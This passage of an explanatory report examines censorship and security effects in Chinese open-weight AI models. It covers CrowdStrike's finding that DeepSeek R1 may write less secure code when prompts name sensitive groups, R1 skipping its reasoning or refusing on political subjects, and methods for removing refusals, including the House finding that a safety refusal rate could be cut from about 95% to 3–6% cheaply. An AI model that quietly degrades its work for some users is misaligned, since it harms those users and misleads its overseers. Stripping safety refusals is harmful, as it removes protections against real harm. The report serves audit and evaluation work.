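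The evidence on security is weaker. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers. If the 19% also comes from a single version, it means about 48. If the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a rise this large in one or two of the 120 altered prompts. CrowdStrike reports that several changes were statistically significant, but does not say how many or whether it corrected for making so many comparisons.

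The Tibet example also changed both the location and the type of system. Secure code may be harder to write for industrial control systems in general. Comparing the Tibetan system with an American one would be fairer, and CrowdStrike's list of prompts included the phrases needed to do so.

If the effect is real, it has several possible causes. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave a certain way on one subject has unintended effects on others. R1 may have learned negative associations with words like "Uyghurs" and, as a result, written less secure code when they appeared in a prompt. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to confirm this.

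Skipped reasoning could also explain the result. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, R1 can stop reasoning step by step when part of a prompt is politically sensitive. CrowdStrike found that models that reason first write more secure code on average, so skipping that step could be enough to make the code less secure. Researchers could test this by comparing the length of R1's reasoning in secure and insecure answers.

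A less political explanation is that R1 associates certain groups with danger. CrowdStrike's prompts also included customers run by the Islamic State, a subject that is sensitive outside China too. If R1 wrote equally insecure code for these customers, Chinese censorship would be a less likely cause, but CrowdStrike did not publish how often that code was insecure.

### What the US government's evaluations found

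CAISI, the AI centre within the US standards institute, tested three DeepSeek models against four American models in September 2025. It found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The announcement does not give the underlying rates, so the ratio could mean 40% against 10% or 4% against 1%.

CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a reason to look for the same results from someone without that interest, though it does not make the measurements wrong. Academic audits have also found more pro-government answers in DeepSeek's models than in American ones.

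CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking measured both censorship and general ability. CAISI found the model highly censored in Chinese, yet it scored 89.3% on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 89.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On a mathematics test it scored 93.1%, against GPT-5's 91.8%. It was further behind GPT-5 in software engineering (56.2% against 63.0%) and on one of the two cybersecurity tests (40.0% against 73.5%).

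A model can therefore be heavily censored and still perform well in general. The good scores are more convincing because the evaluator that reported them had a reason to find faults. But these benchmarks cover few restricted subjects, so they would not reveal an effect like the one CrowdStrike looked for.

### Who uses Chinese models outside China

Chinese companies now supply much of the world's open-weight AI, though their share depends on what one counts. Hugging Face (2026), the main site for sharing such models, counts downloads of all kinds of models, while *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models.

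| Measure | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face | Year to spring 2026 | 41% |
| Downloads of leading language models (Lambert and Brand) | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
| New models adapted from those models (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | 70% |
| Text processed by the top open models on OpenRouter (Lambert and Brand) | January 2026 | 73% |

Alibaba accounts for most of the downloads. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* cites a Hugging Face count of about 2.05 billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

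These figures do not show how many people use the models or how many of those users are outside China. Automated tests can download the same small model thousands of times, while a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. All four shares also leave out closed models such as ChatGPT, which most businesses still prefer. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that 6.1% of Ramp customers that bought AI in July paid for platforms that host open models, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp is a payments company, and the figures come from its spending data.

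An investigation by the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party gives details of how companies use Chinese models. The committees' Republican chairs published the report on 20 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for customer support, on servers in the United States. One model handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. It told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

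People can also use a Chinese model without knowing it. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI. This became public only after an outside developer identified the Moonshot model. Until then, a programmer who wanted to avoid Chinese models after reading CrowdStrike's study would not have known to avoid Composer 2.

The chairs want to restrict these models, and the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) compare them to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress spent billions of dollars to replace. Their claims about Beijing's aims deserve more caution than the usage figures, which come from the companies' own documents and written answers. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists recommendations that include barring the models from federal contract work and creating an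 "AI bill of materials", a record of the components in an AI product. With such a record, Cursor's users would have seen where Composer 2 came from.

### Why companies choose them

Price is the most obvious reason to use Chinese models. Nolan reports that Zhipu charges $0.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash. Anthropic charges $5 for the same amount from its cheaper model, Haiku 4.5, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. But a lower price per token doesn't always make a job cheaper, because models differ in how many tokens and attempts they need. CAISI found in 2025 that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance.

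Open weights also let a company train the model on its own documents, keep customers' data on its own servers and go on using a version that works. A hospital or law firm may value this control more than accurate answers about Taiwan, which its staff may never need. The legal technology company Harvey built its Tenet model on Kimi K3 and says Tenet outperforms leading American models on complex legal tasks.

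A general ban would certainly hamper work like this, and the problem it prevents may rarely arise. In CEIAS's tests, most economic, technological and cultural questions drew clear answers unless they were about Taiwan. Newsrooms, human rights groups and foreign ministries are more likely to encounter the problem because they deal with restricted subjects every day.

### What developers can do

A company that runs the weights on its own servers avoids the maker's filters and unannounced updates, but any restrictions in the weights remain. CrowdStrike ran a copy of R1 without DeepSeek's surrounding software, and the model still refused to help Falun Gong. Renting the same model from a cloud provider can also give different results, as *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found with Amazon's copy of R1.

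Developers can send requests about censored subjects to a second model. Many companies already route easy tasks to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models, so they have the necessary software. Recognising which requests to send is difficult. A keyword list will miss coded names, and a program that checks only the user's question will miss a mention of Tibet in the system prompt.

Suppose that 200 of a company's 10,000 daily requests touch a restricted subject. A router that recognises 90% of these and wrongly diverts 3% of the rest would send 474 requests to the second model, 294 of them unnecessarily. The other 20 sensitive requests would still go to the restricted model. Diverting more requests would reduce the number missed but raise the cost. The second model also needs an audit, since American models refuse some political requests too.

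Developers of search tools can show the retrieved passages beside the answer, so a reader can see that a newspaper reported a massacre even if the answer mentions only an "incident". The software should display what the search engine found instead of letting the generator choose, because a model that leaves a fact out of its answer could also leave out the source. Showing the passages doesn't help if the search missed the document or the reader looks only at the answer. A fixed-passage test, in which every model answers from the same documents, can show how much each one leaves out.

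Developers should retest a model after every update, since a change made for speed or accuracy can also change its political answers. CrowdStrike recommends testing a model in the setting where people will use it rather than relying only on general benchmarks. For a translation service, this would mean translating matched documents about Tibet and about a region that is not a restricted topic. Even good tests will miss subjects that nobody thought to include. Developers should also keep the old version available in case the new one fails.

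Developers can find some failures in daily use by logging answers where R1 skips its reasoning and having people review them. Rager and colleagues examined 300 answers from a distilled R1, half of them refusals. The reasoning was empty in 96% of the refusals, but 40% of the answers with empty reasoning were not refusals. Some of these were short replies to harmless questions, and others were long answers that followed the official Chinese position, which a search for refusal phrases would miss. False alarms would be far more common in ordinary traffic, where refusals are rare.

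Finally, the developer can tell users why an answer is missing, as the Oversight Board recommends for legal restrictions. This is easy when the service's own filter or router stopped the request. When the model refuses, the developer usually doesn't know why, so an honest notice would say that the model declined, name its maker and suggest another source. A notice triggered by refusals can't warn users about reframed answers or insecure code, because these look like normal results.

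### Retraining a model to remove the restrictions

In February 2025, Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of R1 named for the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Perplexity says the retraining was meant to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship while keeping R1's reasoning ability.

According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and built software to detect questions about them. It collected 40,000 prompts in several languages that had triggered censored answers, then trained R1 on factual replies. People and AI judges assessed the new model on more than 1,000 examples to estimate how often it evaded a question or gave an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity reported that the model kept its mathematical and reasoning abilities.

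This could matter to a business. In an example reported by eWeek, R1 gave no forecast in response to a financial question involving Taiwan and instead restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 gave a detailed analysis that included possible Chinese retaliation against the American chip company Nvidia.

Perplexity's tests missed the refusals that Rager and colleagues found in the compressed version, which uses 8 bits per parameter instead of 16. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit version explained that students and workers had led pro-democracy protests there, but the 8-bit version refused without reasoning first.

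Until Perplexity fixed the problem in its API, its customers there were paying for an uncensored model that still censored its answers.

Rounding may explain why the refusals returned. Compression replaces each parameter with the nearest of a small set of values. If retraining moved a parameter from 0.512 to 0.514 and the nearest available value is 0.52, both numbers round to 0.52 and the change is lost. If enough of the changes were this small, compression could bring the old behaviour back. Rager and colleagues did not test this explanation.

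In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) report removing political refusals from an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model without retraining it. The model still refused harmful requests in a standard safety test and scored almost as well as before on general benchmarks. All three work for Multiverse Computing, a company that sells AI models. However, a model that stops refusing may give the state's official account instead.

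Developers who remove political restrictions from a model need to check its safety refusals afterward, because careless removal could also strip out protections against real harm. According to Bot Mutiny, the House investigation reported that someone could cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

Training a different model on a Chinese model's answers may avoid the censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test in which CTGT, an American AI company, used answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash to train a new model for financial work. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the new model answered that evidence shows China held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". On 152 pairs of matched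 prompts, the new model did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship.

This result covers one pair of models, and CTGT sells distilled models, though it says its products don't use Chinese ones. The result also doesn't apply directly to Airbnb or Harvey, which adapted a Chinese model's weights. Their products started with whatever restrictions those weights contained, whereas CTGT trained its new model only on DeepSeek's answers.

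### Whether removing one state's account installs another's

Retraining replaces a model's answers with ones that somebody has chosen. The Decoder reports that Perplexity has not disclosed where it got the replacement answers for R1 1776. If most of them came from American newspapers or models, R1 1776 could have learned American assumptions along with the missing facts. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would not take much training, since Naseh and colleagues needed only ten examples to make a model censor most answers about Taiwan.

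Thomson Reuters, the information company, is more explicit about what replaces the original values. Its document-review model builds on Snowdon, a version of Qwen adapted with Imperial College London. According to Thomson Reuters' *Thomson 1.0 Small*, the training aligns the model's values with a written "Public AI Constitution". A written standard lets an auditor compare the model's answers with the developer's stated aims, though it doesn't make the model neutral.

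*Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers can only approximate neutrality. This argument fits disputes over values, such as whether Taiwan should be independent, but developers do not need to be neutral on documented facts, such as whether soldiers killed protesters in 1989. A test of a retrained model should therefore give separate scores for whether its factual answers are accurate and whether its answers about disputed opinions attribute each position to those who hold it.

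The questions have to cover more than China. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* pairs Tibet with Western Sahara, for example. Liu and colleagues keep a request the same and change only the political target, in English for all models and also in Chinese for the Chinese ones. An auditor could use both methods before and after retraining. These invented results show the share of answers that include the main documented facts:

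| Model | Chinese subjects | American subjects | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 88% | 85% |
| Retrained model A | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| Retrained model B | 86% | 65% | 84% |

A and B would score equally on a test limited to Chinese subjects. The wider test shows that B now leaves out facts about the United States that the original model gave. The auditor should also ask about some false accusations against China, because a model trained to stop defending the Chinese government might start to agree with anything said against it.

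*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* looks for answers that differ from those of a mostly Western group of models, and neither version of R1 stood out on sensitive American subjects. If a retrained model picked up a slant that most Western models share, this method would rate it as normal. An auditor would be more likely to notice the slant by comparing answers with a list of documented facts and using judges from several countries.
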